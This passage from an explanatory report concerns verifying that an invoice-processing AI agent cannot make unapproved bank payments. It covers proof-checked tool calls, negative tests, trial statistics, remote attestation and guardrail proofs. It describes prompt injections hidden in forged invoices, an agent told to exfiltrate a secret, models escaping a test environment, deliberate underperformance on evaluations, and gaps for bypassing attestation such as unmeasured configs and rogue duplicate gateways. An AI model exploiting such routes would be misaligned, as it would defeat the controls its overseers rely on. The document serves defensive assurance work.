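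Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses hold throughout for any agent, including a malicious one. The proof requires the agent to be isolated, meaning it can affect the world only through calls the Airlock has accepted. Then a tool has the same possible effects whichever agent calls it, so people can check the tool's model once and reuse it. If the agent could also delete emails directly while a mail tool was running, the mail tool's model would have to allow for that.

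Because the Airlock only checks proofs, the contract may contain clauses that no general algorithm can decide. However, a harmless call does not run if the agent cannot find a proof in time. Ciliberto and colleagues have checked their theorems by computer and published the code, but they leave for later work how often agents would find the proofs and what resources this would take.

### If the model is wrong

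One possible objection is that all these proofs apply to a description of the system, such as a graph of services or a model of a tool. If the description leaves out a nightly job that transfers money from an account, the transfer still happens even though the proof is valid.

Ciliberto and colleagues accept that a proof relates a system to a model and never the model to the world. Their reply is to state exactly what must be true for the result to carry over, and to have a named party answer for each condition. For the invoice firm, the main conditions would be:

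| Condition | What it requires | Who could support it |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | The agent acts only through the Airlock | Whoever operates the Airlock |
| Coverage | The models include everything that can happen to the recorded drafts and payments | The bank, and whoever runs the firm's other programs |
| Fidelity | The Airlock's records remain a true description of the drafts, releases and payments at the bank | The bank, and whoever wrote the code that keeps the records |
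| Adequacy | The clauses rule out every payment that the parties want to exclude | The firm and its customer |

A model can be inaccurate and still meet the coverage condition, as long as its errors only allow too much. If the firm isn't sure which drafts the job releases, the model can allow the job to release any of them. The agent can then prove fewer calls safe, but the guarantee still holds. Records can also be overestimates. If the Airlock records the maximum cost of each payment before it sends the instruction, the recorded total is never less than what the bank takes, provided the bank respects the maximum.

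This answers part of the objection. An auditor who asks "what else can release a draft?" is asking about coverage, and the table shows who must answer. But if everyone has forgotten the nightly job, they will all confirm in good faith that the models are complete. To claim coverage is to claim that nothing else can happen, which is the same kind of negative claim that the firm set out to prove about its agent.

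The claim that the rules never permit the action is easier to support, though, because it concerns ordinary programs, which people can inspect and which do not look for ways around a refusal. The claim also stays the same when the firm changes its model.

The seL4 record shows that proofs can keep defects out of the part of a system they cover, but Ciliberto and colleagues also cite a study that traced failures in verified systems to their specifications and their interactions with unverified components. The invoice firm should therefore spend more effort on the list of services in its graph than on the solver. To complete that list, it can ask the bank for every token and standing instruction on the account, and trace each debit on the May statement to the person or program that caused it.

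## Testing the restriction, and what a clean result shows

The solver's answer covers every request that the rules describe, but the gateway and the bank may not behave as described. Checking this requires a negative test, in which somebody attempts the forbidden payment to see whether it fails. The test is easy to do badly because a payment can fail for many reasons unrelated to the restriction.

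### Attempting the payment

Suppose an employee of the invoice firm sends the bank a payment request from her laptop, gets an error and shows the auditor a screenshot. The error proves very little. The laptop may hold different credentials from the agent's machine, or the bank may have been down for maintenance. On 28 May, after making its changes to the job, the gateway and the approval rule, the firm therefore runs a fuller test:

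1. **Direct attempt.** A tester logs in to the rented machine under the agent's user account and uses the agent's token to request a payment of one cent to the auditor's own bank account. No model takes part, so the result does not depend on whether a model would have made the request.
2. **The agent's attempt.** The tester orders the agent to make the same payment by any means it can find. It may try a route that the tester did not think of.
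3. **Permitted action.** With the same token and from the same machine, the tester creates a draft payment of one cent to the same account, which the finance manager then deletes. If the bank refuses the draft too, the token may have expired, and the refusal in step 1 shows nothing about the PAY scope.
4. **Reason for the stop.** The tester finds the bank's answer to each payment request and checks that it gives the missing PAY scope as the reason.
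5. **Effect.** The auditor checks that the cent has not arrived, instead of relying on the agent's account of what it did.

The tester may also have written the payment request incorrectly. To rule this out, the director creates a temporary token with the PAY scope, and the tester sends the same request with it from a machine that the agent cannot reach. The bank should hold the payment until the finance manager releases it, and the cent should then arrive. This also tests the approval rule, which the agent's own token never triggers because the bank rejects the request first. Afterwards the director cancels the temporary token, and the tester checks that the bank rejects it.

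The amount of the test payment matters too. If nobody had removed the bank's exemption for payments below 50 euros, the bank would still hold a test payment of 100 euros, and the approval rule would seem to work. A test payment of one cent would reveal the mistake by going through without approval.

### When a failure counts as enforcement

Silva, Carvalho and Feitosa, in *Beyond Guardrails* (2026), give separate names to outcomes that a tester might otherwise record simply as "blocked". They distinguish the path through the agent's tools from a direct path, such as a script that runs in the same environment. Their definitions, with examples from the invoice firm, are:

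| Outcome | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural non-attempt | The agent had a path to the effect and did not try it | The agent could read a PAY token but never used it |
| Interface unavailable | The agent's tools offer no path to the effect | The agent has no tool named "pay" |
| Observed denial | Somebody tried a path, the effect did not occur, and explicit evidence attributes this to a denial | The bank's answer to a payment request gives the missing PAY scope as the reason |
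| Unattributed stop | Somebody tried a path and the effect did not occur, but there is no such evidence | The connection to the bank timed out |
| Cross-layer divergence | A direct path produces the effect, although the agent's own path is unavailable or ended in an observed denial | A script makes the payment that the harness refused |

Only an observed denial is evidence that something enforced the restriction. In step 2 of the firm's test, the agent may simply answer that it must not make payments. This is a behavioural non-attempt, and it doesn't show whether the bank would have blocked a payment. If both paths fail, Silva and colleagues first rule out unrelated faults, and even then they limit the conclusion to the resource, destination, operation and configuration tested.

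In their experiment, Silva and colleagues ran an agent with a small model, Qwen3.5 9B, in three configurations of the same software. One was permissive, and another took several tools away from the agent. In the hardened configuration, only the administrator could read a certain file, and the network routes in the test did not lead to a certain server. A document in the agent's project contained an attacker's order to read a secret value from the file and send it to the server, which kept its own record of what arrived. The researchers also attempted both actions directly:

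| Configuration | Direct reads of the secret | Direct connections to the server | Runs in which the agent got the secret | Runs in which it tried to reach the server | Runs in which it reached the server |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Fewer tools | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Hardened | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

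Removing tools did not work as well as hardening, though someone who looked only at the last column might conclude that it did. With fewer tools, the agent still got the secret in six runs, and every direct connection reached the server. The evidence does not show why the agent's own five attempts to reach the server failed. The environment may have refused them, or the agent may have written the address wrongly, so these are unattributed stops.

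The result for the hardened configuration is more convincing. The agent tried to read the secret in eight of the ten runs and never got it. The configuration still let programs start other programs, and the agent finished its legitimate task in eight runs, so the environment still worked. The experiment used one model, one file and one server, and Silva and colleagues do not claim that the rates apply elsewhere. They also warn that a direct attempt is evidence about the agent only if it is made under the same conditions as the agent's runs, which is why the firm's tester logs in under the agent's account.

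Testers should count attempts separately from effects. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, on its more complex tasks in one simulated environment, Llama 3.1 attempted a violation in 82 per cent of cases. In another environment, it counted successful violations instead, and the rate was 41 per cent. A tester who recorded only successes would have thought the model far better behaved than it was. For the invoice firm, a high rate of attempts would not disprove the claim, but it would mean that the claim depends entirely on the bank.

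### Which rule stopped the request

The best evidence for a denial is often the error message. AWS's *Troubleshoot access denied error messages* distinguishes an explicit denial, where a policy forbids the action, from an implicit denial, where no policy allows it. The message usually gives the type of policy responsible. AWS (2026) announced a change in January that lets messages about explicit denials also identify the exact policy. If the firm kept its gateway's bank token in AWS storage, a tester on the agent's machine could request the token and check that the message identifies the policy meant to protect it.

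If several types of policy would each deny a request, the AWS error message includes only one of them, so the test is evidence only for that one. A firm that relies on a second barrier has to test it with the first one absent, as the invoice firm did when it tested the approval rule with a temporary PAY token. Expired credentials and badly signed requests can also cause errors, so the words "access denied" alone don't show that a policy blocked the request.

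### How many clean trials

If the bank refuses the agent's token because of its scope, repeating the request a minute later tells testers little. But a model may respond differently each time, so testers repeat trials of its behavior. Suppose the firm gives its agent *n* forged invoices, each with hidden text that orders a payment, and the agent never attempts a payment. Its true rate of attempts could still be above zero, and testers need to work out how high it could be.

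Call this rate *p*. If the trials are independent, the probability that all *n* are clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper bound is the rate at which such a result would have a probability of only 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives this formula for small medical trials. Up to 31 per cent of patients on a certain cancer drug permanently lose some hearing. If seven patients take the drug with a protective treatment and none loses hearing, one can conclude with 90 per cent confidence that the rate with the treatment is below 31 per cent, but not that the treatment is harmless.

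For larger *n* the bound is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who were reporting operations without any complications, for series of more than 30 patients. One can also turn the formula round and ask how many clean trials it takes to exclude a given rate with 95 per cent confidence:

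| Rate to exclude | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 59 |
| 1 per cent | 299 |
| 0.1 per cent | 2,995 |
| 0.01 per cent | 29,956 |

Lower confidence requires fewer trials. *CORE-RL* (2026), which applies the same method to programs that learn by trial and error, needs about 45 clean trials to exclude a 5 per cent rate at 90 per cent confidence.

"95 per cent confidence" means that if the true rate were 1 per cent or more, fewer than 5 in 100 such series of 299 trials would come out clean. It does not mean there is a 95 per cent probability that the rate is below 1 per cent.

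Many tests of agents are much smaller than this. *BARC-Bench* (2026), which gives agents harmless requests that are dangerous to fulfil, runs each task five times and counts the agent as reliably safe only if all five attempts are clean. This is stricter than a single attempt, but five clean attempts exclude only rates above 45 per cent for that task, and an agent that fails one attempt in ten would still pass 59 per cent of the time. The ten clean runs in Silva and colleagues' hardened configuration exclude rates above 26 per cent (they give 28 per cent, from a slightly different formula). Ten runs are too few to show much by themselves, so their case for the hardened configuration rests mainly on the file's permissions and the failed direct reads.

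The same arithmetic shows why repeated attempts help an attacker. If the true rate is 1 per cent, the probability of at least one success in 300 attempts is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent. If only the model's good behaviour protects the account, a firm could pass a test with 299 clean trials, correctly report a rate below 1 per cent, and still be very likely to lose money to a forger who sends 300 invoices. With 20 forged invoices, the chance of at least one success would be about 18 per cent.

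The bound also holds only if the tester would have detected any violation. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were when a study reports zero events, how many patients the researchers followed and for how long. If the firm's tester counts only tool calls, they will miss scripts that contact the bank directly.

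### Claiming that a capability is absent

Two papers from ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, examine what tests can establish about a model. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treat the claim that a model cannot do something as a one-sided statistical test. The evaluator sets a threshold, such as success in 1 per cent of attempts, then assumes that the model's true success rate is at least that high. The evaluator may reject that assumption only if the test results would be very unlikely were it true.

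A reanalysis of published data found that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings had too few trials to support the thresholds implied by their policy claims. For example, 20 clean trials exclude only success rates above 14 per cent, so they can't support a claim that the model succeeds less than once in a hundred attempts.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also propose a sequential test, in which the evaluator updates the evidence after every trial and stops once it passes a limit set in advance. When the capability is truly absent, the test needs up to 40 per cent fewer trials on average for the same guarantees. Any valid method still needs at least 59 clean trials to exclude a rate of 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, because a model with exactly that rate would produce 58 clean trials slightly more than 5 per cent of the time. The sequential test can therefore save trials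 only compared with plans that allow for more than this minimum, for instance to tolerate an occasional success.

An evaluator who tests for several capabilities has more chances to be wrong. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the permitted 5 per cent chance of error among the capabilities. To rule out a 1 per cent rate for each of five ways of paying, with 95 per cent confidence in all five conclusions together, the invoice firm would need 459 clean trials for each one instead of 299.

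*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) examines when a finite set of tests can justify a claim about a much larger set of tasks. Tests can often justify a claim about average performance. If the tester draws inputs independently from a stated distribution, the estimate is valid for any model, whatever its internals, but only for that distribution. If the firm wants a separate rate for each of several unrelated kinds of invoice, the number of trials needed grows in proportion to the number of kinds, but when the kinds overlap enough, one pool of test invoices can serve them all with far fewer trials.

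Claims about every possible input are much harder to support. Suppose each input consists of 40 yes-or-no features, which makes about 1.1 trillion possible inputs. The model either never fails or fails on a block of about a million neighbouring inputs somewhere among them. A tester who tries 100,000 inputs has at most a 9 per cent chance of hitting the block. Choosing each input in light of earlier answers does not help, because all the answers are the same until the first hit. In most cases, then, the tester sees the same clean record whether the model never fails or fails on a million inputs.

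Wu, Sima and Szpankowski prove a general version of this for small logical circuits. They expect something similar to hold for neural networks but have not proved it. The result is consistent with the rule of three. After 100,000 clean random trials, the rule correctly gives a failure rate below 0.003 per cent, and a million failures in 1.1 trillion inputs is well below that. But the failure rate is the wrong measure if somebody is looking for the block.

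They also give parity functions as an exception. A parity function computes whether the number of ones among chosen bits of the input is odd. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so ten random inputs will expose a wrong one more than 99.9 per cent of the time. A few tests are enough here because the tester knows in advance how the untested inputs relate to the tested ones.

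### Where the statistics stop

The rule of three comes from medicine, where nobody is trying to cause the complication being counted. Its assumptions are weaker for AI agents, because somebody is often trying to make the agent perform the restricted action.

Trials are seldom independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan that used strong prompt injections (hidden instructions like those in the forged invoices). A single attempt succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time, and the success rate rose to 33.6 per cent within ten attempts and 63 per cent within 100. If the attempts had been independent, those last two rates would have been about 38 and 99 per cent. Presumably some situations are easy to attack and others hard, so attempts on the same one tend to succeed or fail together. If the invoice firm runs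 ten trials with each of 30 forgeries, it may get 300 clean trials. But if the outcome depends almost entirely on the forgery, these are equivalent to only about 30 independent trials, and the upper bound rises from 1 per cent to nearly 10.

An attacker also searches for a weak point instead of sampling at random. According to VentureBeat, a technology news site, Anthropic found no successful injection in 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment. If the attempts are treated as independent trials, this excludes success rates above 1.5 per cent in that environment. The result did not carry over to a graphical interface without extra safeguards, where a single attempt against the same model succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time and the chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6 per cent. VentureBeat later reported that an attacker who adapted to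 the model's responses succeeded in 7.03 per cent of single attempts against the newer Claude Opus 4.8 in a coding environment, or 2.09 per cent with safeguards. This shows that a clean result in one series of coding tests does not guarantee a clean result in the next, though it does not prove that the newer model is weaker, because the attacks also differed.

More recent models have better figures. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attack on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios. If each scenario counts as an independent trial, this result excludes attack success rates above 2.3 per cent. On a broader benchmark, however, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives attack success rates of 0.2 per cent for one attempt and 2.0 per cent within 15 attempts, the best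 result of any model in the comparison.

A better model may succeed where an earlier one tried and failed. Test results give only a lower bound on a model's abilities, and *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that nobody can be certain how far above it the true level lies. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* reports that in the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models left their test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability, so no earlier list of known weaknesses could have included it.

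UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, accepts test results as part of an argument that a system is not capable enough to be dangerous. It also wants an explanation of why the tests were sufficient, such as evidence that testers drew out the model's full ability and that the model did not deliberately underperform. Its confidence in such an argument falls as models approach a concerning level of capability. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which calculates limits of this kind for agents' multi-step tasks, likewise warns against treating them as unconditional, because they depend on assumptions that audits do not test, including that results carry over to real use.

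### A gateway's refusals and a model's refusals

All this might also count against testing the bank. A tester sees only the bank's answers, and *A Theory of Black-Box Tests* (2020) confirms that such tests cannot show that a sample covers all of a system's behaviour. The bank's software might contain a forgotten exception for payments with a certain reference number, just as a model might have a hidden block of failures.

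With the bank, people can know how the untested answers relate to the tested ones. According to the bank's documentation, the check depends on the token's scope and does not depend on the amount, the payee or anything the agent writes. If that is right, a token that is refused for one cent would also be refused for 4,200 euros, much as ten inputs are enough for a parity function. For its own gateway, the firm can also have a solver analyse the rules for every possible request, so the tests only have to show that the running gateway applies those rules. Nobody can give a comparable description of why a model refused an order, so its refusals support only an estimate of how often it refuses.

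Tests of a gateway should therefore cover different cases instead of repeating the same one. The firm's tester would request a draft of exactly 5,000 euros, which the gateway should allow, and one of 5,000.01 euros, which it should refuse. The tester would then try to release a payment with the agent's token, which should fail, and with the director's, which should succeed. The tester would also disconnect the supplier list and check that the gateway then refuses new drafts. Repeating a test is useful where timing matters, as when a supplier's account number changes between the finance manager's approval and the payment.

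| | The bank's check on the token | The model's refusal of forged orders |
|---|---|---|
| What the answer depends on | The token's scope and the bank's code | The model's weights and everything in its input |
| Repeating the same request | Gives the same answer unless something has changed | May give a different answer |
| What a clean result supports | The bank refuses payment requests made with this token, if the documentation is right | With 299 clean independent trials, the model attempts a payment in less than 1 per cent of similar cases |
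| What one failure shows | The agent can pay without approval if no other barrier stops the payment | The model sometimes attempts a payment, although the bank may still refuse it |

For the claim about June, the auditor should give most weight to the bank's refusals, together with the permitted draft that worked and the reason given in each of the bank's answers. The 300 forged invoices measure how often the agent would attempt a payment that the bank has to block, which is useful to know but is not part of the proof. The runs in which the tester ordered the agent to pay by any means are more valuable when the agent manages to pay, because that reveals a route that the firm's list had missed and that the firm can close before 1 June.

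## Showing an outsider which software was running

The solver analysed one policy file, and the tester tried one gateway on 28 May. The auditor still needs to know whether the gateway ran the tested program with the analysed file throughout June. A list of the files on the machine proves little, because the firm administers the machine. Remote attestation is better evidence. In remote attestation, the machine's processor or the cloud platform signs a statement of which software the machine loaded.

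After the changes in May, the gateway's policy file has three rules. The invoice agent may create drafts of up to 5,000 euros, the director may release any payment, and the agent may not release any. Suppose the gateway also holds a PAY token that the director uses for salaries. If someone replaced the policy file, the agent might be able to use that token for any debit the bank's approval rule does not cover.

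### Measuring what the machine loads

Normally, whoever administers a machine can read and change the memory of every program on it. A trusted execution environment is a part of the machine that the hardware isolates from the administrator and the cloud provider's software. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains how AMD's server processors do this for a virtual machine, a complete computer simulated in software. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the provider's software never receives, and it detects attempts to alter the contents.

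A security processor on the same chip measures the virtual machine as it starts. It takes the initial contents one page (a block of memory) at a time and computes a hash, which is a fingerprint of the data. If *h*(*k*) is the hash after page *k*, then:

*h*(*k*) = SHA-384(*h*(*k* − 1), SHA-384(page *k*), address, type, permissions)

SHA-384 is a standard hash function. Each hash includes the previous one, so the last hash, called the measurement, depends on every byte measured, where it was placed and the order in which the bytes were added. If the policy file is part of the initial contents, changing 5,000 to 50,000 in rule 1 changes the measurement.

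The auditor then obtains and checks a report as follows:

1. **Challenge.** The auditor's program sends the gateway a random number that nobody could have predicted.
2. **Report.** The gateway combines this number with the public key of its encrypted connection and passes a hash of the two to the security processor. The processor puts the hash into a report with the measurement and its firmware versions, and signs the report.
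3. **Certificates.** The chip's signing key comes from secrets that AMD fused into it during manufacture. AMD's root key vouches for a key for the processor family, which in turn vouches for the chip's key. The auditor checks this chain against a known copy of AMD's root certificate, and checks that AMD has not revoked the chip's certificate.
4. **Contents.** The auditor checks that the hash from step 2 is correct, that debugging is off, that the firmware is recent enough and that the measurement has the expected value.

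The random number prevents the firm from presenting an old report. The security company Trail of Bits found this precaution missing when it audited a WhatsApp service that lets AI models process users' messages in such environments. Its *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that nothing in the reports tied them to a particular connection, so an attacker who had broken into one environment once could have saved its report and connection keys and impersonated it indefinitely. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, fixed this before launch by including a random value from each connection in the report.

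### From a measurement to readable source code

The auditor needs to know which software the expected measurement corresponds to. If the firm simply provides that measurement, a matching report proves only that the gateway runs whatever software the firm measured.

A reproducible build solves this. The firm gives the auditor the gateway's source code, the policy file and exact instructions for building the image, which is the set of files the machine loads at startup. The auditor builds the image independently and computes its measurement. The auditor's image must match the firm's byte for byte. Asad and colleagues note that a timestamp inside a program or an unspecified library version is enough to make them differ.

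*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the same method for testing a company's secret model on an outsider's secret questions. It points out that every honest person who rebuilds the software gets the same measurement, so one published mismatch is enough to expose a substitution. The customer can therefore rely on the auditor's rebuild, or on anyone else's. The processor's firmware is an exception because it is closed-source and nobody outside the manufacturer can rebuild it.

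Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) explains that the app compares the measurement with a ledger kept by a third party before it connects. Users do not rebuild anything themselves. Trail of Bits reports that Meta has made progress towards fully reproducible images but still finds them hard to achieve. The invoice firm's gateway should be easier to reproduce because it is a much smaller system, although its image also includes an operating system.

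If the measurements match, the auditor knows that the gateway started with the program and the three rules that the solver analysed. The auditor still relies on the solver, and on whoever worded the claim, for whether those are the right rules.

### Settings and changes after the measurement

AMD's measurement typically covers the virtual machine's start-up firmware, the core of its operating system, a small initial file system and the command line that starts it. It does not cover disks the machine opens later or programs it downloads. If the firm kept the policy file on such a disk, someone could delete the rule against releases and the gateway would still produce the expected measurement.

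Trail of Bits found this type of flaw in WhatsApp's service. The system loaded configuration files after the measurement, and a malicious employee could have used a setting in them to make it run extra code. The measurement also omitted descriptions of the machine's hardware, so the software that runs the virtual machine could have added a fake device to them and gained access to the protected memory. In both cases the report would still have passed every check. Meta restricted what the configuration files may contain and made the start-up program verify the hardware descriptions.

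These were two of the 28 issues Trail of Bits reported, of which eight were serious. Meta fixed 16 completely and four partly, and did not fix the other eight, which were minor. Trail of Bits thinks negative tests would have caught many of the 28, so the invoice firm should try starting its gateway with an altered policy file and check whether the measurement changes.

The finance manager adds to the list of suppliers during June, so the list cannot be part of the image. The measured program therefore has to guard against a forged list, for example by accepting a new version only if it carries the finance manager's digital signature. The auditor can then confirm from the source code that the program checks the signature, without knowing in advance what the list will contain.

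The software may also change after it starts. Trask and colleagues give the example of an administrator who logs in remotely and alters the code after an outsider has received the signed hash. The measurement covers only the software as it started, so a later report from the same virtual machine would contain the same measurement. The firm should leave remote login out of the image and make the gateway read its policy file only when it starts. Changing the rules would then require a new image, with a new measurement.

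Even then, a report from 1 June does not show what ran on 12 June, because the firm could have shut the gateway down and started another in its place. Hourly challenges would leave gaps of up to an hour. The firm could instead attach a report to every request that the gateway sends, so that the evidence covers each action.

The measurement also does not reveal flaws in the measured program. If a carefully written request can make the gateway skip a rule, the auditor will still receive a valid report. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes attestation for AI systems that score grant applications and describes the same limit. Attestation can certify that the right model and scoring rules processed the unaltered application, but not that the score was fair.

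### Proof-of-Guardrail

An attested gateway leaves the agent itself unmeasured. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, bring the agent into the protected environment as well. They start from the problem that people who use an agent online cannot tell whether its developer really runs the guardrail that the developer advertises. The developer may not want to show anyone the agent's prompts, so the proof has to work without revealing them:

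1. The developer puts a public guardrail into a wrapper program, through which all the agent's inputs, tool calls and outputs must pass.
2. The environment loads the wrapper and measures it.
3. The wrapper loads the private agent, which the measurement does not cover.
4. For each answer, the environment signs a document containing the measurement and a hash of the user's question and the answer.
5. The user checks the signature, compares the measurement with that of the published wrapper and recomputes the hash.

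Jin and colleagues built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, with GPT-5.1 as its model. They used Nitro Enclaves, AWS's form of trusted execution environment, in which AWS rather than a chip maker signs the document. People chatting with the agent on Telegram, a messaging service, could ask it for the proof. The hash in this version did not include the question, so the proof did not tie an answer to a particular question.

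To check the implementation, they simulated tampering:

| What they changed | Detected | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|
| A line of the guardrail's code | 10 of 10 times | The measurement |
| One byte of the signed document | 100 of 100 times | The signature |
| The answer shown to the user | 100 of 100 times | The hash |

Any correct implementation should detect these changes, so the perfect scores mainly show that the software works as designed. The simulated attacks did not include attempts to break into the environment or trick the guardrail.

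They used two guardrails. Llama Guard 3, a classifier, judged whether questions and answers were safe, and Loki checked factual claims by searching the web. The average times, in milliseconds, were:

| Task | With the proof | Ordinary machine | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 546.7 | 421.2 | 29.7 per cent |
| Answers to the questions used with Llama Guard 3 | 2,828 | 2,050 | 38.0 per cent |
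| Loki | 20,408 | 15,964 | 27.8 per cent |
| Answers to the questions used with Loki | 2,408 | 1,930 | 24.8 per cent |

Jin and colleagues give the average increase as 34 per cent, which is the average of the first two rows. The average of all four is 30 per cent, but times varied so much between questions that the difference hardly matters. Producing the signed document took another 97.8 milliseconds, and checking it took 5.1.

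The machine cost 18.5 times as much per hour, 19.2 cents instead of 1.04. The enclave needs a larger machine because it has to hold its entire operating system and all its software in memory. A firm that already rents a larger machine would see a smaller increase.

The guardrails themselves made many mistakes. Llama Guard 3 caught 54 per cent of the unsafe content, and only 59 per cent of what it flagged was unsafe. Loki caught 81 per cent of the false claims, but 29 per cent of the claims it flagged were true.

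This is one reason why Jin and colleagues write that their proof "should not be interpreted or advertised as proof-of-safety". Another is that the guardrail has to be public, so a dishonest developer can practise against it until the agent's misleading answers get through. A financial news agent could then give bad advice along with a valid proof. The unmeasured agent might also run commands inside the enclave and bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest preventing this by letting developers add text, such as prompts, but not programs.

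The proof also depends on services outside the enclave. Llama Guard 3 ran on another company's servers, so the measurement covered the code that called the classifier but not the classifier itself.

If the invoice firm used a classifier to review its agent's calls, a proof of this kind would show that nobody had switched it off. But the classifier would still be a setting, so attestation is more useful for the gateway, whose rules the solver has already analysed.

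### The second gateway

Suppose someone at the firm starts a second gateway on another machine, leaves out the rule against releases and copies the director's PAY token to it. The attested gateway still produces valid reports, while the second produces none because nobody knows to ask for one. If the agent can reach the second gateway, it can make payments that the first would block.

This gap matters more for exclusions than for most other uses of attestation. A WhatsApp user cares only about what is running on the machine that receives her message, but the invoice firm claims that no route to an unapproved payment existed anywhere. Attestation can show that one restricted gateway ran, but it cannot rule out an unrestricted gateway with the same powers.

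A short proof by Zhao explains why more reports would not help. June might have only the attested gateway or a second gateway as well. The auditor would receive the same attestation reports in either case, so any fixed rule for reading them must give the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong if there is a second gateway, and "contradicted" would be wrong if there isn't, so a rule that never gives a wrong verdict can only return "undecidable". Zhao states this for claims about an agent's actions, but the argument also applies to claims about the routes open to the agent.

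Software is easy to copy, and Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) argue in *AI Identity* that nobody can enforce an agent's uniqueness without tying the agent to hardware. Shared credentials make the problem worse, because if two programs send the same API key, the bank cannot tell from the key which of them made a request. *AI Identity* cites a survey in which 45.6 per cent of organisations ran agents on shared API keys.

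### Releasing the key only to attested software

The second gateway is dangerous only because it has a PAY token. The firm can therefore narrow the gap by making the token available only to software with the right measurement. If the gateway runs in a Nitro Enclave, this could work as follows:

1. The director creates the PAY token at the bank, encrypts it with a key held in AWS's key service and deletes the readable copy.
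2. When the gateway starts, it sends the key service the encrypted token and a signed document with its measurements.
3. The key service compares these with the values in the key's policy and, according to AWS, allows the decryption only if they match.
4. The service encrypts the token again with a public key that AWS takes from the signed document, so only the enclave that sent the document can read the reply.

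A gateway without the rule against releases has a different measurement and gets no token. An exact copy of the approved gateway would get one. The copy would apply the same rules, so an outright ban would still hold, but a limit such as 500 euros a day might not, because two gateways that keep separate totals could together let through 1,000 euros.

The key's policy is itself a setting that anyone with the right permissions can change. Anjuna sells software for such enclaves, and its documentation page *Updating the KMS policy to authorize AWS Nitro Enclaves* warns that if the firm also lets the account's general access rules govern the key, any administrator of those rules can write one that bypasses the attestation condition. The auditor should therefore ask for the history of both the key's policy and the general access rules.

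Old versions of the image are another danger. The May policy file let any program in the group "accounting" release payments below 50 euros. If the key's policy still accepts the May image's measurement, someone could start that image in June and it would receive the token. The firm has to remove the old measurement when it adds the new one.

The key service also cannot control copies of the token made before it was encrypted. The director may have pasted the token into an email, or a nightly backup may have saved it. If the agent can read such a copy, it can send a payment request without going through the gateway, and the attestation reports will still be valid. The firm cannot prove that the director deleted every copy.

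It would be better if no readable copy of the credential had ever existed outside the gateway. The gateway could create its own pair of keys inside the protected environment and keep the private one there. The attestation report would contain a hash of the public key, and the bank would register that key after checking the report. *RFC 9334*, a description of attestation from the internet standards body IETF, gives the example of a bank's system that refuses to deal with another system unless it is known to be in a good state. If the invoice firm's bank did this, and its records showed no other credential that could start payments in June, a second gateway would have had no credential for starting them. The measured program would still have to be free of flaws that let someone extract the private key.

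A bank that issues tokens as secret strings does not offer this protection. A simpler remedy is for the invoice firm's director to pay salaries in the bank's app and cancel the PAY token before 1 June. The bank's history can then show that no valid PAY token existed in June, and any copies of the cancelled token will no longer work.

### Trust in the manufacturer and the host

Attestation largely replaces trust in the firm with trust in AMD or AWS. This is still useful because the manufacturer, unlike the firm, has no interest in the result of the audit. Trask and colleagues argue that the cloud provider and the chip maker would have to collude to deceive the user, but this applies only when they are separate companies. In Jin and colleagues' system, AWS both hosts the enclave and signs the attestation document.

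The manufacturer can also make mistakes. Asad and colleagues cite researchers who used only software to extract the secret behind the signing keys from an older generation of AMD processors. An attacker with that secret could forge reports for the affected chips. AMD has fixed the flaw that the attack started from, but auditors still have to reject outdated firmware. They must also read the firmware's version from AMD's certificate. WhatsApp's service originally relied on the version in the report, and Trail of Bits points out that compromised firmware could have falsified it.

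Researchers also published attacks in 2025 that can defeat these protections if the attacker has physical access to the running machine. The auditor should therefore ask where the gateway is. If it is in a cloud provider's data centre, the firm's employees cannot normally touch it. If it were in the firm's own office, the auditor would have to trust the firm not to tamper with it.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of compliance

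A zero-knowledge proof does not require trust in hardware. It shows that a computation followed a stated rule without revealing the input data. The prover turns the computation into a large set of equations and commits to secret values that solve them. The prover then answers random checks that someone without a solution would almost certainly fail. The verifier does not have to repeat the computation.

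Creating such a proof takes far more work than running the computation. Bicakci writes that researchers have produced proofs for selected neural networks, but that doing so still takes a prohibitive amount of work for language models with tens of billions of parameters. He regards them as a medium- to long-term alternative for systems of that size.

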